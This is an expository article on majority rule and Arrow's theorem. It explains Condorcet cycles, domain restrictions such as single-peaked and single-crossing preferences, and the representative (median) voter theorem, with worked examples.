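# Majority rule, the median voter and Arrow's theorem when preferences are single-crossing

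## Majority cycles, Arrow's theorem and restrictions on preferences

Social choice theory studies how a group can turn its members' preferences into a collective decision. Its oldest problem is that majority rule can produce cycles. A majority vote gives a clear answer between two options, but with three or more, a group of consistent voters may prefer x to y, y to z and z to x. Whatever the group then picks, most of its members would rather have something else. Economists and political scientists have looked for patterns in voters' preferences that prevent such cycles. One such pattern is single-crossing preferences, where the voters can be lined up so that, for any two options, everyone who prefers one stands to the same side of everyone who prefers the other. With an odd number of voters and no ties in their rankings, the majority then ranks all the options exactly as the middle voter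 does.

An alternative is something people vote on, such as a candidate, a tax rate or a policy. A ranking lists the alternatives from best to worst, and it is strict if it has no ties. The notation "xyz" means the ranking with x first, y second and z third. A profile gives one ranking for each voter. Comparing every pair of alternatives by majority vote produces the majority relation, in which x is above y if more voters prefer x to y than prefer y to x. This relation is a ranking only if it is transitive, meaning that whenever x is at least as good as y, and y is at least as good as z, x is at least as good as z.

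Majority preference can cycle with only three voters and three alternatives. If the voters rank the alternatives xyz, yzx and zxy, from best to worst, then majorities of two to one prefer x to y, y to z, and z to x.

| Vote | Voter 1 (xyz) | Voter 2 (yzx) | Voter 3 (zxy) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x against y | x | y | x | x wins 2–1 |
| y against z | y | y | z | y wins 2–1 |
| x against z | x | z | z | z wins 2–1 |

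Each voter's preferences are consistent, but the majority relation forms a cycle. The Marquis de Condorcet described this "paradox of voting" in 1785. This profile has no Condorcet winner, the modern term for an alternative that beats every other in pairwise votes.

The cycle matters in practice because deliberative bodies often vote on two proposals at a time and carry the winner forward. If x meets y first, x survives and then loses to z. If y meets z first, the final winner is x, and if x meets z first, it is y, so whoever sets the order of the votes picks the outcome. In *A Difficulty in the Concept of Social Welfare* (1950), Kenneth Arrow thought the US Congress had recently shown the cycle in a pure form, with three options for federal aid to education: no aid, aid to public schools only, and aid to both public and parochial schools.

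### Arrow's theorem

Arrow asked whether some other method of combining preferences could do better. He wrote down conditions that any acceptable method should meet and asked which methods meet them. He studied social welfare functions, which are rules that turn each allowed profile into one ranking for society, possibly with ties. The allowed profiles make up the rule's domain.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* (2014) gives the conditions in their later standard form, which differs slightly from Arrow's 1950 list. Unrestricted domain requires the rule to work for every logically possible profile. With three voters and three alternatives, there are 2,197 profiles, since each voter can rank the alternatives in 13 ways when ties are allowed. Society's preference must be a complete and transitive ranking. Under weak Pareto, if every voter strictly prefers x to y, so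 does society. Non-dictatorship excludes any rule under which one particular voter's strict preferences become society's in every profile.

The remaining condition, independence of irrelevant alternatives, is the least obvious. Society's ranking of x and y may depend only on how the voters rank x against y. Arrow illustrated the condition with a rule that violates it, a points system of the kind that clubs use. A first place earns four points, a second three, a third two and a fourth one. Two members rank the candidates xyzw and a third ranks them zwxy, so x wins with 10 points to z's 8. If y, whom all three members like less than x, is struck out and the points are recounted with three, two and one for the remaining places, x and z tie at 7, although every member still ranks x against z as before.

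Arrow proved that, with three or more alternatives, no social welfare function meets all five conditions. To illustrate the argument with two voters, suppose society ranks x above y whenever voter 1 prefers x to y and voter 2 disagrees. Suppose also that voter 1 ranks the alternatives xyz, from best to worst, and voter 2 ranks them yzx. Society then ranks x above y, and it ranks y above z because both voters do. By transitivity it ranks x above z, even though voter 2 prefers z to x. By independence, only the voters' preferences between x and z can affect this ranking, so society ranks x above z whenever voter 1 prefers x to z and voter 2 disagrees. Arrow repeated this step with other rankings to show that voter 1 wins every dispute about every pair and is therefore a dictator. Treating every dispute as a tie also fails, because the ties violate transitivity.

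Majority rule meets all of Arrow's conditions except transitivity. It respects unanimity, it compares x and y by counting votes on x and y alone, and on an unrestricted domain it has no dictator. It fails transitivity only because an unrestricted domain includes profiles like Condorcet's. Three voters with strict rankings of three alternatives can form 216 profiles, and only 12 of these produce a cycle. In those 12, the voters hold between them either xyz, yzx and zxy or the reversed rankings zyx, xzy and yxz. Arrow's conditions require a transitive ranking for every profile, so even these few cycles are enough for majority rule to fail.

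One might instead question the demand for transitivity. James Buchanan objected in 1954 that Arrow had applied to groups a kind of rationality that belongs to individuals. Arrow later answered that a transitive social ranking makes the final choice independent of the path by which the group reaches it, which is what the order-of-votes problem calls for. Charles Plott showed that a weaker property, quasi-transitivity, is enough for this. It requires strict preferences to be transitive but not ties. Weakening the requirement in this way helps only slightly. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy recounts, Allan Gibbard proved that if social preferences need only be quasi-transitive and Arrow's other conditions still hold, every rule that satisfies them is an oligarchy, in which some group gets its way whenever its members agree and each member can veto a strict social preference against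 their own. Majority rule violates even quasi-transitivity, because Condorcet's cycle consists of strict preferences.

### Restricting the domain

Arrow himself concluded in the 1950 paper that another way out was to keep the other requirements and give up the condition that a rule must work for a wide range of individual rankings. He had argued for a wide domain because someone who designs a rule without knowing anything about the voters' tastes has to prepare for all of them. But a designer who knows that certain profiles will never occur can ignore those. If selfish people are dividing a pie, for instance, the designer need not plan for anyone who wants a smaller slice.

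Two chapters of Arrow's book *Social Choice and Individual Values* (1951) take up this possibility, and *Arrow on domain conditions* (Barberà, Berga and Moreno, 2019) traces the work that followed. Chapter VI reaches a negative result for an economy of selfish consumers. An example from Arrow's earlier paper shows why selfishness doesn't restrict preferences enough to avoid the impossibility. Two people share ten units each of two goods, and the first person can receive 5 and 1 units, 4 and 2, or 3 and 3, with the rest going to the second. No division gives either person more of both goods than another division does. Any ranking of the three divisions is therefore consistent with being selfish and preferring more to less, so the impossibility still holds in full. With only one good, the difficulty disappears because each person can rank the divisions only by how much they receive.

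In Chapter VII Arrow considered two kinds of similarity among voters. In the first, which he called the idealist position and associated with Rousseau and Kant, everyone shares the same view of the social good. In the second, which is much weaker and has proved far more useful, people judge the alternatives along a common dimension but disagree about which point on it is best.

Arrow first held that his impossibility theorem needs only one free triple, meaning three alternatives that every voter may rank in any way. Julian Blau showed in 1957 that one free triple is not enough when there are more than three alternatives. For example, suppose voters may rank x, y and z freely, but each must place a fourth alternative, w, at either the very top or the very bottom. Society can copy voter 1's ranking of x, y and z, and place w wherever voter 2 places it. The result is always a ranking, it respects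 unanimous preferences, and society's preference between any two alternatives depends only on voters' preferences between those two. Yet there is no dictator, because voter 2 alone decides where w goes and has no say over the ranking of x, y and z.

Blau repaired the theorem by requiring every triple to be free, and in the 1963 edition of his book Arrow adopted the unrestricted domain that most textbooks now use. Murakami (1961), in *A Note on the General Possibility Theorem of the Social Welfare Function*, accepted Blau's criticism but complained that the repaired theorem rested on far stronger assumptions than Arrow's and so had less practical significance. Later work supports part of that complaint. Kalai, Muller and Satterthwaite proved in 1979, as Barberà and colleagues report, that dictatorship already follows when all voters have the same set of admissible rankings and a series of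 overlapping free triples connects every pair of alternatives to every other pair.

Majority rule can cycle if the domain contains even one free triple, meaning three alternatives that voters may rank in any order. Three voters can then hold Condorcet's three rankings of those alternatives, however preferences over other alternatives are restricted. A domain on which majority rule never cycles must therefore exclude at least one ranking of every triple.

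### Single-peaked preferences and Sen's value restriction

The economist Duncan Black gave the best-known answer, single-peaked preferences, in 1948, three years before Arrow's book. A profile is single-peaked when the alternatives can be lined up so that each voter likes them less the further they lie on either side of that voter's favourite. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of three bears who must agree on the temperature of their porridge. Papa likes it as hot as possible, Mama as cold as possible, and Baby prefers warm, then hot, then cold. Ordering the temperatures from cold to hot shows that this profile is single-peaked. Warm beats both hot and cold by two votes to one, and hot beats cold by the same margin, so the majority relation is a ranking with warm at the top.

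Black considered a committee that votes on each motion against every other and adopts the one that defeats all the rest, as Vlek explains in *Duncan Black*. His theorem is that, with an odd number of voters and single-peaked preferences, the winning motion is the median of the voters' favourites. If the median favourite, m, is put against any alternative to its right, everyone whose favourite is m or lies to the left of m votes for m, and they are more than half of the voters. By symmetry, m also defeats any alternative to its left. Black also showed that under these conditions the whole majority relation is transitive. The "median" in his theorem refers to a favourite's position along the line of alternatives, not a position in a line of voters.

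Condorcet's profile, which consists of the rankings xyz, yzx and zxy, is not single-peaked under any ordering of the alternatives. When three alternatives are arranged on a line, a voter with single-peaked preferences never ranks the middle one last, because it is either the favourite or lies between the favourite and a less preferred alternative. But each alternative in Condorcet's profile is ranked last by one voter, so none of them can be the middle one.

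Sen (1966), in *A Possibility Theorem on Majority Decisions*, found a condition that covers single-peakedness and several other restrictions. A profile satisfies value restriction if every triple contains some alternative that no voter ranks first among the three, or that no voter ranks in the middle, or that no voter ranks last. Single-peaked profiles satisfy it because the alternative between the other two on the line is never ranked last. In single-caved profiles, each voter has a least favourite point on the line and likes alternatives more the further they lie from it, so the alternative between the other two is never ranked first. Under Ken-Ichi Inada's condition that preferences separate the alternatives into two groups, some alternative in each triple is never ranked in the middle. Sen's condition is more general than each of these because different triples can satisfy it in different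 ways.

Value restriction excludes cycles because any two majorities have a member in common. Suppose x beats y, y beats z and z beats x, each with more than half of the votes. Some voter belongs to both the majority for x over y and the majority for y over z, and so ranks them xyz. Likewise, some voter must rank them yzx and another zxy. Those three rankings put every alternative in every position, which value restriction forbids. With an odd number of voters and strict rankings there are no ties, and any longer cycle contains a cycle of three, so the majority relation must be transitive.

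The condition is also necessary when applied to a whole domain. Puppe and Slinko (2018), in *Condorcet Domains, Median Graphs and the Single-Crossing Property*, list it among several equivalent descriptions of a Condorcet domain, a set of strict rankings from which no profile can produce a majority cycle. The equivalence holds because the six strict rankings of a triple divide into the two cyclic sets met earlier: xyz, yzx and zxy, and zyx, xzy and yxz. If the domain contains all of either set, three voters can form a cycle. If it lacks a ranking from each set, the two missing rankings agree on the position of exactly one alternative, which therefore never takes that position in the domain. For example, if xyz and zyx are missing, y is never in the middle.

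Value restriction is too strict a test for a single profile, as *A simple proof of Sen's possibility theorem on majority decisions* points out. If three of five voters have the ranking xyz, one has yzx and one has zxy, value restriction fails, but the majority relation is still xyz because three voters are a majority. This result depends on how many voters have each ranking, whereas a domain condition has to rule out majority cycles however many voters have each admissible ranking.

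When rankings are strict, then, value restriction is a complete test for cycles, but it is less helpful for explaining why voters would have such preferences. Dietrich and List (2010), in *Majority voting on restricted domains*, describe it as technical and hard to interpret, whereas single-peakedness has an obvious source in a left–right spectrum or a scale of costs. They also distinguish a family of conditions that order the voters, as single-crossing does, rather than the alternatives, as single-peakedness does.

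The idea developed over several papers. Kevin Roberts used an ordering of voters in 1977 to study votes on income taxes. Grandmont (1978), in *Intermediate Preferences and the Majority Rule*, studied preferences for which a voter who stands between two others agrees with them wherever they agree with each other. Paul Rothstein named the condition "order restriction" in *Order restricted preferences and majority rule* (1990), and in 1991 he showed that such profiles have a representative voter whose strict preferences match the majority's. Gans and Smart (1996), in *Majority voting with single-crossing preferences*, showed that the order restrictions in the earlier literature either imply or are equivalent to one general single-crossing condition, which depends only on how voters rank the alternatives.

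## Three voters and three alternatives: why the median voter's ranking is the majority's

Suppose three voters rank the alternatives xyz, xzy and zyx, from best to worst. They disagree about every pair, as Condorcet's three voters do, but their majority relation has no cycle. Saporiti (2009) uses this profile in *Strategy-proofness and single-crossing* as a basic example of single-crossing preferences.

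| Vote | Voter 1 (xyz) | Voter 2 (xzy) | Voter 3 (zyx) | Cut | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| x against y | x | x | y | between voters 2 and 3 | x wins 2–1 |
| x against z | x | x | z | between voters 2 and 3 | x wins 2–1 |
| y against z | y | z | z | between voters 1 and 2 | z wins 2–1 |

For each pair of alternatives, a single cut in the line of voters separates the supporters of one from the supporters of the other. The cut for y and z lies further left than the other two. A majority prefers x to z and z to y, and also x to y, as transitivity requires. The majority relation is therefore the ranking xzy, which is the same as voter 2's.

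Only voter 2 is on the winning side of every pairwise vote. Voter 1 is alone in preferring y to z, and voter 3 is alone on the other two pairs. When one voter disagrees with the other two about a pair, a single cut can separate the two sides only if that voter stands at an end of the line. Voters 1 and 3 must therefore stand at the ends, with voter 2 in the middle. Condorcet's profile of xyz, yzx and zxy cannot be ordered this way, because each voter is alone on one pair and all three would have to stand at an end.

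### Ordering the voters, or the voters and the alternatives

Rothstein's order restriction involves only an order of the voters. *Map of Elections* (2024) defines it as requiring that the voters can be ordered so that, for each pair of alternatives a and b, those who prefer a to b form a prefix or a suffix of the order. This means they form an unbroken block that starts at one end. The block may be empty or contain everyone, which covers pairs on which all the voters agree. The same order has to work for every pair, but the cut between the two groups can fall in a different place each time.

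Elkind, Lackner and Peters (2022), in *Preference Restrictions in Computational Social Choice*, explain the name "single-crossing" with a picture. Each voter's ranking is a column with the favourite at the top, and the columns follow the order of the voters. A line for each alternative connects its positions in the columns. In a single-crossing profile, any two lines cross at most once. In the example, the lines for y and z cross between voters 1 and 2, and the line for x falls from first place to last between voters 2 and 3, crossing both of the others.

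A profile can be single-crossing even if its voters are first listed in the wrong order. If the same three voters are listed in the order xzy, xyz, zyx, the two who prefer z to y are on either side of the one who prefers y to z. Swapping the first two voters puts both who prefer z on the same side.

Elkind and colleagues prove that if all the rankings are different, a single-crossing profile has only one valid order, apart from its reverse. The first voter in a valid order disagrees with the second about some pair. That pair has only one cut, so the first voter disagrees with everyone else about it too, and must stand at an end in any valid order. Repeating the argument for the remaining voters fixes their order up to reversal. The first voter must stand next to the second, because on any pair that divides the second voter from the last, the first sides with the second. Reversing the order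 leaves the same voter in the middle, and voters with identical rankings can trade places without changing the middle ranking.

A second definition, common in economics, orders the alternatives as well as the voters. Saporiti's version requires that both can be ordered from left to right so that, if a voter prefers the right-hand alternative of any pair, every voter further right does too. If the alternatives are policies on a political scale, moving right along the line of voters can switch support from the more left-wing of two policies to the more right-wing one, but never the reverse. The example satisfies this definition with the alternatives in the order x, y, z. Voters 2 and 3 prefer z to y, and only voter 3, who is furthest right, prefers y or z to x.

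Gans and Smart proved that the two definitions are equivalent. To show this for strict rankings, suppose first that a profile satisfies the definition with two orders. For any pair of alternatives, if a voter prefers the right-hand one, so does every voter further right. Its supporters are therefore all at the right end of the line and the other alternative's supporters are all at the left end, so one cut separates the two groups.

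Now suppose that only an order of the voters is given. Saporiti derives an order of the alternatives by placing one alternative to the left of another when the voters who prefer the first stand to the left of those who prefer the second. Voter 1 is always in the left-hand block, so this order is voter 1's ranking, with the favourite furthest left. In the example it is x, y, z. A voter who prefers the right-hand alternative of a pair disagrees with voter 1 and so belongs to the right-hand block, as does everyone further right. If all the voters agree about a pair, nobody prefers the right-hand alternative, and the condition holds automatically. The rankings must be strict, because a tie in voter 1's ranking would leave two alternatives without an order.

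It also relies on the freedom to choose the order of the alternatives. Suppose the alternatives are budgets, with y the smallest, x the next and z the largest, and the definition has to use that order. Voters 1 and 2 prefer x to the smaller y, so they would have to stand to the right of voter 3. But voter 3 prefers z to the smaller x, and so would have to stand to the right of voters 1 and 2. The profile therefore fails the definition with this order, although it still satisfies order restriction. Saporiti and Tohmé (2003), in *Single-Crossing, Strategic Voting and the Median Choice Rule*, use the name "broad single-crossing" for the version in which both orders can vary with the profile, and show that this version is equivalent to order restriction.

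Sometimes only the voters have an obvious order. Saporiti quotes an example from David Austen-Smith and Jeffrey Banks in which policy makers redistribute wealth without changing who is richer than whom. People can be ordered from poorest to richest, but the possible distributions of wealth have no natural order.

### The representative voter theorem

Rothstein's *Representative Voter Theorems* (1991) defines a representative voter, in a profile with an odd number of voters, as someone whose strict preference for any x over any y implies that x beats y by majority rule. Such a voter is decisive in that profile. By the theorem, the median voter is representative in every single-crossing profile with an odd number of strict rankings.

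To prove it, let there be 2k − 1 voters, numbered along a valid order, so that voter k has k − 1 voters on each side. Suppose voter k prefers x to y. A single cut separates voter k from the voters who prefer y, if there are any, so at least one side of voter k has no one who prefers y. The k − 1 voters on that side and voter k all vote for x, which gives x at least k of the 2k − 1 votes, a majority.

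The same argument applies to every pair, so the majority relation is voter k's ranking. The voters who join voter k to form the majority can differ from pair to pair. In the example, where k is 2, voter 1 joins voter 2 in supporting x against y and x against z, and voter 3 joins voter 2 in supporting z against y.

The median voter may be the only person who holds the majority's ranking. Suppose that, of 101 voters, 50 have the ranking xyz, one has xzy and 50 have zyx. The voter with xzy is number 51 in the line and is therefore the median voter. The voters with xyz agree with the median voter that x is better than both y and z, and the voters with zyx agree that z is better than y. Each of the median voter's three preferences therefore wins by 51 votes to 50, which makes the majority's ranking xzy.

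This doesn't make that person a dictator in Arrow's sense, because their ranking prevails only when the other voters' rankings put them in the middle. If one of the voters with zyx changes to xyz, 51 voters have xyz, and one of them is now the median voter. The majority relation becomes xyz, and the former median voter loses the vote between y and z by 51 to 50.

### Winners on every agenda

The median voter's ranking is transitive, so the majority relation is too. The median voter's favourite is the Condorcet winner. In the three-voter example this is x, which wins a series of pairwise votes whatever their order.

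The theorem also covers votes on only some of the alternatives. The set on offer is called the agenda, and in politics it is often a small part of what is possible. Removing an alternative doesn't change how anyone compares the others, so the same order of voters and the same cuts still work. The same median voter is therefore decisive on every agenda. If x is removed, for example, the group chooses z, voter 2's favourite of the remaining two. With single-peaked preferences, by contrast, the decisive voter can change with the agenda.

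Saporiti and Tohmé reach this result differently, using the order of the alternatives. They show that, on any agenda, the voters' favourites never move left as we go right along the line of voters. Suppose Ann stands to the left of Bob but her favourite, a, lies to the right of his favourite, b. Ann prefers a to b, and a is the right-hand alternative, so by the definition with two orders Bob must also prefer a to b. But b is his favourite, so this is a contradiction.

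In the example, the voters' favourites from left to right are x, x and z when all three alternatives are on offer, and y, z and z when only y and z are. The median favourite is the middle voter's in both cases, so it wins here, as it does under single-peaked preferences by Black's theorem. Anyone who knows the order of the alternatives can find this winner by asking each voter only for a favourite. Finding the complete majority ranking requires the median voter's whole ranking.

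### What the condition leaves free

Single-crossing doesn't restrict the shape of any individual ranking. With the alternatives in the order x, y, z, voter 2 prefers both extremes to the middle, so that ranking is not single-peaked. A profile with one voter is always single-crossing, and so is a profile with two, because a cut between the two voters separates them on every pair where they disagree. The condition can fail only when there are at least three different rankings.

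Saporiti shows how varied the rankings can be with three alternatives. Adding a voter with the ranking zxy between voters 2 and 3 of the example gives the sequence xyz, xzy, zxy, zyx. No other ranking can be added without violating single-crossing. But the sequence xyz, yxz, yzx, zyx is also single-crossing, with the alternatives in the same order x, y, z. Together the two sequences contain all six strict rankings, so the condition limits which rankings can occur together but doesn't exclude any ranking by itself.

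That limit becomes severe as the number of alternatives grows. Neighbouring voters with different rankings must disagree about at least one pair, and each pair can switch only once along the line. Since m alternatives form m(m − 1)/2 pairs, a single-crossing profile contains at most m(m − 1)/2 + 1 different rankings. For three alternatives this is four of the six possible rankings, and for five it is 11 of 120. Elkind and colleagues construct profiles that reach the limit for any number of alternatives. They start with one ranking and move its top alternative down one place at a time until it is last. Next they move the second alternative down until it is just above the first, and so on until the original ranking is reversed.

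A profile has fewer different rankings when several pairs switch at the same point. *Map of Elections* gives an example with four alternatives and the rankings abcd, abdc, dacb and dcba. One pair switches between the first and second voters, three between the second and third, and two between the third and fourth. All six pairs switch, but the profile has only four different rankings, while a single-crossing profile with four alternatives can have up to seven.

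### Adding a voter with the ranking yzx

If a fourth voter with the ranking yzx joins the original three, the profile is no longer single-crossing. The new voter agrees with voter 3 on x against y and on x against z, but with voter 1 on y against z. Every vote now splits the voters two against two, and in a valid order the two voters on each side must be next to each other. The votes involving x require this of voters 1 and 2 and of voters 3 and 4. The vote between y and z requires it of voters 1 and 4 and of voters 2 and 3. That makes four pairs of neighbours, but a line of four people has only three, so no order is valid. Removing any one of the four voters makes the profile single-crossing again.

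Majority rule still gives a transitive result, although not a very useful one. Every vote ties two to two, so the majority relation ranks all three alternatives equally. A fifth voter with any of the four rankings would break every tie, and the majority relation would then be that voter's ranking. If the fifth voter has xzy, for example, the result is xzy, as it was with the original three voters.

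More generally, no number of voters with these four rankings can produce a majority cycle. Each ranking places x first or last, never in the middle, so Sen's value restriction holds. Puppe and Slinko use the same four rankings, with different letters, as an example of a domain on which the majority relation of an odd number of voters is always one of the domain's own rankings. Single-crossing is sufficient for a transitive majority relation when the number of voters is odd, but this example shows that it isn't necessary.

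If the fourth voter has the ranking yxz instead, this voter can't fit into the line either. Anyone who puts y first agrees with voter 1 and not voter 2 about y and z, and so must be on voter 1's side of voter 2. But they also agree with voter 3 and not voter 2 about x and y, and so must be on voter 3's side, which is the opposite one. This time the majority relation of the four voters isn't transitive, because x beats z by three votes to one while y ties with both. If voter 1 then stays away, the other three have the rankings xzy, zyx and yxz, and x beats z, z beats y and y beats x, each by two votes to one.

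## A single-peaked committee in which no member's ranking matches the majority's

Suppose a three-member committee must choose a budget of 1, 2, 3 or 4 million, labelled w, x, y and z. Member 1 ranks them xyzw, member 2 ranks them zyxw and member 3 ranks them yxwz. Saporiti uses these three rankings, without the budgets, as an example of preferences that are single-peaked but not single-crossing.

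The rankings are single-peaked on the line w, x, y, z. Member 1 wants 2 million, member 3 wants 3 million and member 2 wants as much as possible, and each likes budgets less as they move away from that favourite in either direction. Single-peakedness doesn't restrict how members compare budgets on opposite sides of their favourites. Member 1 prefers 4 million to 1 million, while member 3 prefers 1 million to 4 million despite wanting a larger budget than member 1 does.

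| Vote | Member 1 (xyzw) | Member 2 (zyxw) | Member 3 (yxwz) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x against y | x | y | y | y wins 2–1 |
| x against z | x | z | x | x wins 2–1 |
| y against z | y | z | y | y wins 2–1 |
| w against x | x | x | x | x wins 3–0 |
| w against y | y | y | y | y wins 3–0 |
| w against z | z | z | w | z wins 2–1 |

The majority relation is the ranking yxzw, which no member holds. Member 3 comes closest, with the median favourite, y, and the majority's second choice, x. As Black's theorem requires, y beats every other budget. But if only w and z are available, z wins by two votes to one, with member 3 in the minority. Member 3's ranking therefore correctly predicts the committee's choice from all four budgets but not its choice between w and z.

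Applying Black's theorem repeatedly, removing the winner each time, gives the majority's ranking. With all four budgets on offer, the favourites of members 1, 2 and 3 are x, z and y respectively, and the median is y. Without y, their favourites are x, z and x, and the median is x. Without x as well, they are z, z and w, and the median is z. No member favours the median at every stage, so the majority's ranking combines parts of different members' rankings.

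The majority's ranking is still single-peaked on the same line, as it is for any single-peaked profile with an odd number of voters. Let m be the median favourite, and let b lie between m and another alternative a. More than half of the voters have their favourite at m or on the side of m away from a. They all prefer b to a, so the majority does too. A member could therefore hold the ranking yxzw and the profile would still be single-peaked, but no member does.

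### Why no order of the members works

By the representative voter theorem, a single-crossing committee of three has a member whose ranking matches the majority's, so this committee isn't single-crossing. The table also shows this directly, because only member 1 prefers x to y, only member 2 prefers z to x, and only member 3 prefers w to z. In a single-crossing order, a member who is alone in a preference must be at one of the two ends of the line, and here, as in Condorcet's profile, all three members would have to be at an end.

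Ordered by favourite budget, from smallest to largest, the members are 1, 3, 2. If their preferences were single-crossing in this order, then whenever one member preferred the larger of two budgets, every later member would too. But members 1 and 2 prefer 4 million to 1 million, while member 3, who comes between them, prefers 1 million.

If the members judged budgets only by their distance from a favourite amount, some member's ranking would match the majority's. When voters and alternatives are points on a line and each voter prefers the nearer of any two alternatives, the midpoint between the two separates their supporters, so the profile is single-crossing as well as single-peaked. The converse is false, since Elkind, Faliszewski and Skowron (2014), in *A Characterization of the Single-Peaked Single-Crossing Domain*, construct a profile with both properties that no placement of voters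 and alternatives on a line can produce.

Conversely, the previous section's profile of xyz, xzy and zyx is single-crossing but not single-peaked. As in Condorcet's profile, each alternative is some voter's last choice, so none can be the middle one on a line. Neither condition therefore implies the other.

### Comparing the conditions on three alternatives

In the 1990 paper that named order restriction, Rothstein found that if one examines each triple of alternatives separately, order restriction is weaker than single-peakedness and stronger than Sen's value restriction.

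To see this for strict rankings, take three alternatives in the order x, y, z on the line. The single-peaked rankings are xyz, yxz, yzx and zyx, the four in which y isn't last. They form one of the previous section's two single-crossing sequences, so every profile that is single-peaked on a triple is also single-crossing on it. The other sequence, xyz, xzy, zxy, zyx, in which y is never first, isn't single-peaked.

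These two sequences are the only single-crossing routes from xyz to zyx. Puppe and Slinko note that a single-crossing set of rankings that cannot be enlarged contains two opposite rankings, so any other such set only relabels the alternatives. A profile is therefore single-crossing on a triple exactly when some alternative is never last or some alternative is never first. Value restriction also allows an alternative that is never in the middle, which adds only profiles that contain all four of the rankings xyz, xzy, yzx and zyx, or the same pattern with other labels. As the previous section showed, voters with those four rankings cannot be put in a single-crossing order.

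The committee satisfies order restriction on every triple, but no single order of its members works for all of them. On x, y and z, the members' rankings are xyz, zyx and yxz, so member 3 must be in the middle. On w, y and z, they are yzw, zyw and ywz, so member 1 must be in the middle. Single-crossing requires one order that works for every pair of alternatives, so the committee is not single-crossing. This is the smallest such example possible. It needs at least four alternatives because single-peakedness implies single-crossing when there are only three, and at least three voters because any two voters are single-crossing.

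Single-peakedness can also hold on every triple and fail for the whole profile. Suppose two voters have the rankings wxyz and wzyx. Each triple is single-peaked because it contains an alternative that neither voter ranks last, which is y in the triple x, y, z and w in every other triple. On a line that makes the whole profile single-peaked, y would have to lie between x and z, since one voter ranks z last of those three and the other ranks x last. The first voter prefers both x and w to y, so y can't lie between x and w, and w must be on the same side of y as x. The second voter prefers both z and w to y, so w must also be on the same side of y as z. No such line exists, because x and z are on opposite sides of y.

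According to Barberà and colleagues, Miguel Ballester and Guillaume Haeringer proved in 2011 that a profile is single-peaked exactly when two conditions hold. Every triple of alternatives must include one that no voter ranks last among the three, and no two voters may conflict over four alternatives in this way.

### Counting the rankings

For a given line of m alternatives, there are 2^(m − 1) single-peaked rankings, because building one from the bottom up takes m − 1 steps, each with two choices. The last place must go to one of the two ends of the line, the next-to-last place to one of the two ends of what remains, and so on until one alternative is left for the top.

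The previous section's limit for single-crossing profiles, m(m − 1)/2 + 1 different rankings, is much smaller when there are many alternatives. Each of the m(m − 1)/2 pairs of alternatives has at most one cut, so the cuts divide the line of voters into at most m(m − 1)/2 + 1 segments, and all voters in a segment have the same ranking.

| Alternatives | All strict rankings | Single-peaked on a given line | Single-crossing, at most |
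|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 6 | 4 | 4 |
| 4 | 24 | 8 | 7 |
| 5 | 120 | 16 | 11 |
| 10 | 3,628,800 | 512 | 46 |

With four alternatives the two numbers differ by only one, and the committee shows why. The eight single-peaked rankings on the line w, x, y, z are wxyz, xwyz, xywz, xyzw, yxwz, yxzw, yzxw and zyxw. Leaving out xyzw gives a single-crossing sequence of seven, in which each ranking differs from the next by one switch:

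wxyz, xwyz, xywz, yxwz, yxzw, yzxw, zyxw.

The sequence could include xyzw instead of yxwz, but not both. Between the two ends, x and y must switch, and so must w and z. Only x and y have switched in yxwz, and only w and z have switched in xyzw. If the sequence included both rankings, the pair that had switched in the first would have to switch back before the second. These are the rankings of members 3 and 1, whose disagreement kept the committee from being single-crossing.

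Any number of voters can share a ranking, so these figures are for different rankings, not voters. The single-crossing limit can be hard to meet in a large electorate. If voters submit 47 different rankings of ten candidates, the profile isn't single-crossing. A single-peaked profile could include up to 512.

Despite the smaller number, single-crossing is not a special case of single-peakedness, since a single-crossing set can include rankings such as xzy, which ranks y last even though y is in the middle of the line x, y, z.

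### When every alternative is somebody's favourite

Such dips occur only when some alternative is no member's first choice. Puppe (2016), in *The Single-Peaked Domain Revisited*, calls a domain minimally rich if every alternative comes first in at least one of its rankings, and proves that every minimally rich single-crossing domain lies inside a single-peaked one.

We order the alternatives along a line by the leftmost voter's ranking. Suppose that voter ranks a above b and b above c, and that another voter, Carl, ranks b below both a and c. By minimal richness we can include a voter, Beth, whose favourite is b. The leftmost voter and Beth prefer b to c, and Carl prefers c to b, so Beth must stand between the leftmost voter and Carl. But those two prefer a to b while Beth prefers b to a, which violates single-crossing. So no voter ranks b below both a and c, and the profile has no dips on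 this line.

In the profile of xyz, xzy and zyx, nobody's favourite is y. Adding a voter who puts y first would make the domain minimally rich but destroy single-crossing, as the previous section showed for both yzx and yxz. In the sequence of seven rankings above, every alternative is ranked first at least once, and all seven rankings are single-peaked. With more than three alternatives, a minimally rich single-crossing domain is always only part of the full set of single-peaked rankings.

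Puppe derived the result from a broader theorem about domains on which an odd number of voters always has a transitive majority relation. Such a domain must be single-peaked if it is minimally rich, contains two completely opposite rankings and is connected. A domain is connected if one can get from any ranking in it to any other by repeatedly swapping two neighbouring alternatives without leaving the domain. Every single-crossing domain can be enlarged to contain two opposite rankings and be connected, so only minimal richness is left to check. Puppe presents the theorem as a reason to assume single-peaked preferences if one already wants consistent majorities and these other properties. It doesn't show that real preferences are single-peaked.

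Whether minimal richness is reasonable depends on the vote. If the candidates in an election can vote and each prefers to win, every candidate is somebody's favourite. If the alternatives are all the possible tax rates, many may be nobody's first choice.

Elkind and colleagues proved in 2014 that the profiles that are both single-peaked and single-crossing are exactly those obtained by removing voters from single-crossing profiles in which every alternative is somebody's favourite. A profile with both properties may have alternatives that no voter ranks first, but one can always add voters who do and keep the profile single-crossing.

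Removing the alternatives that are nobody's favourite from a single-crossing profile always leaves a single-peaked one, because the profile remains single-crossing and every remaining alternative is somebody's favourite. Bhattacharya and Pramanik (2026) use the same restriction in *A simple characterization of single-peaked domains* to extend their theorem to domains that aren't minimally rich.

### Top monotonicity

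*Top Monotonicity* (Barberà and Moreno, 2008) defines a condition, based on voters' favourites, that covers both single-peaked and single-crossing preferences. For strict rankings, a profile is top monotonic if the alternatives can be lined up so that each voter prefers b to c whenever b is somebody's favourite and lies between that voter's own favourite and c. Single-peakedness requires this even when nobody ranks b first. The original definition also covers ties. *Core-Stable Committees under Restricted Domains* (2021) calls it complex and somewhat counterintuitive, but proves that it is equivalent to this simpler definition for strict rankings.

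Every single-peaked profile is clearly top monotonic. Single-crossing profiles are too, which we can show using the definition that orders the alternatives as well as the voters. Suppose Ann's favourite is a, Bob's is b, and a, b and c are ordered from left to right. Bob is then to Ann's right, because favourites never move left as we go right along the line of voters, as the previous section showed. If Ann preferred c to b, Bob would too, because he is to her right and c is to the right of b, so b would not be his favourite. Ann therefore prefers b to c. The same argument works with left and right reversed.

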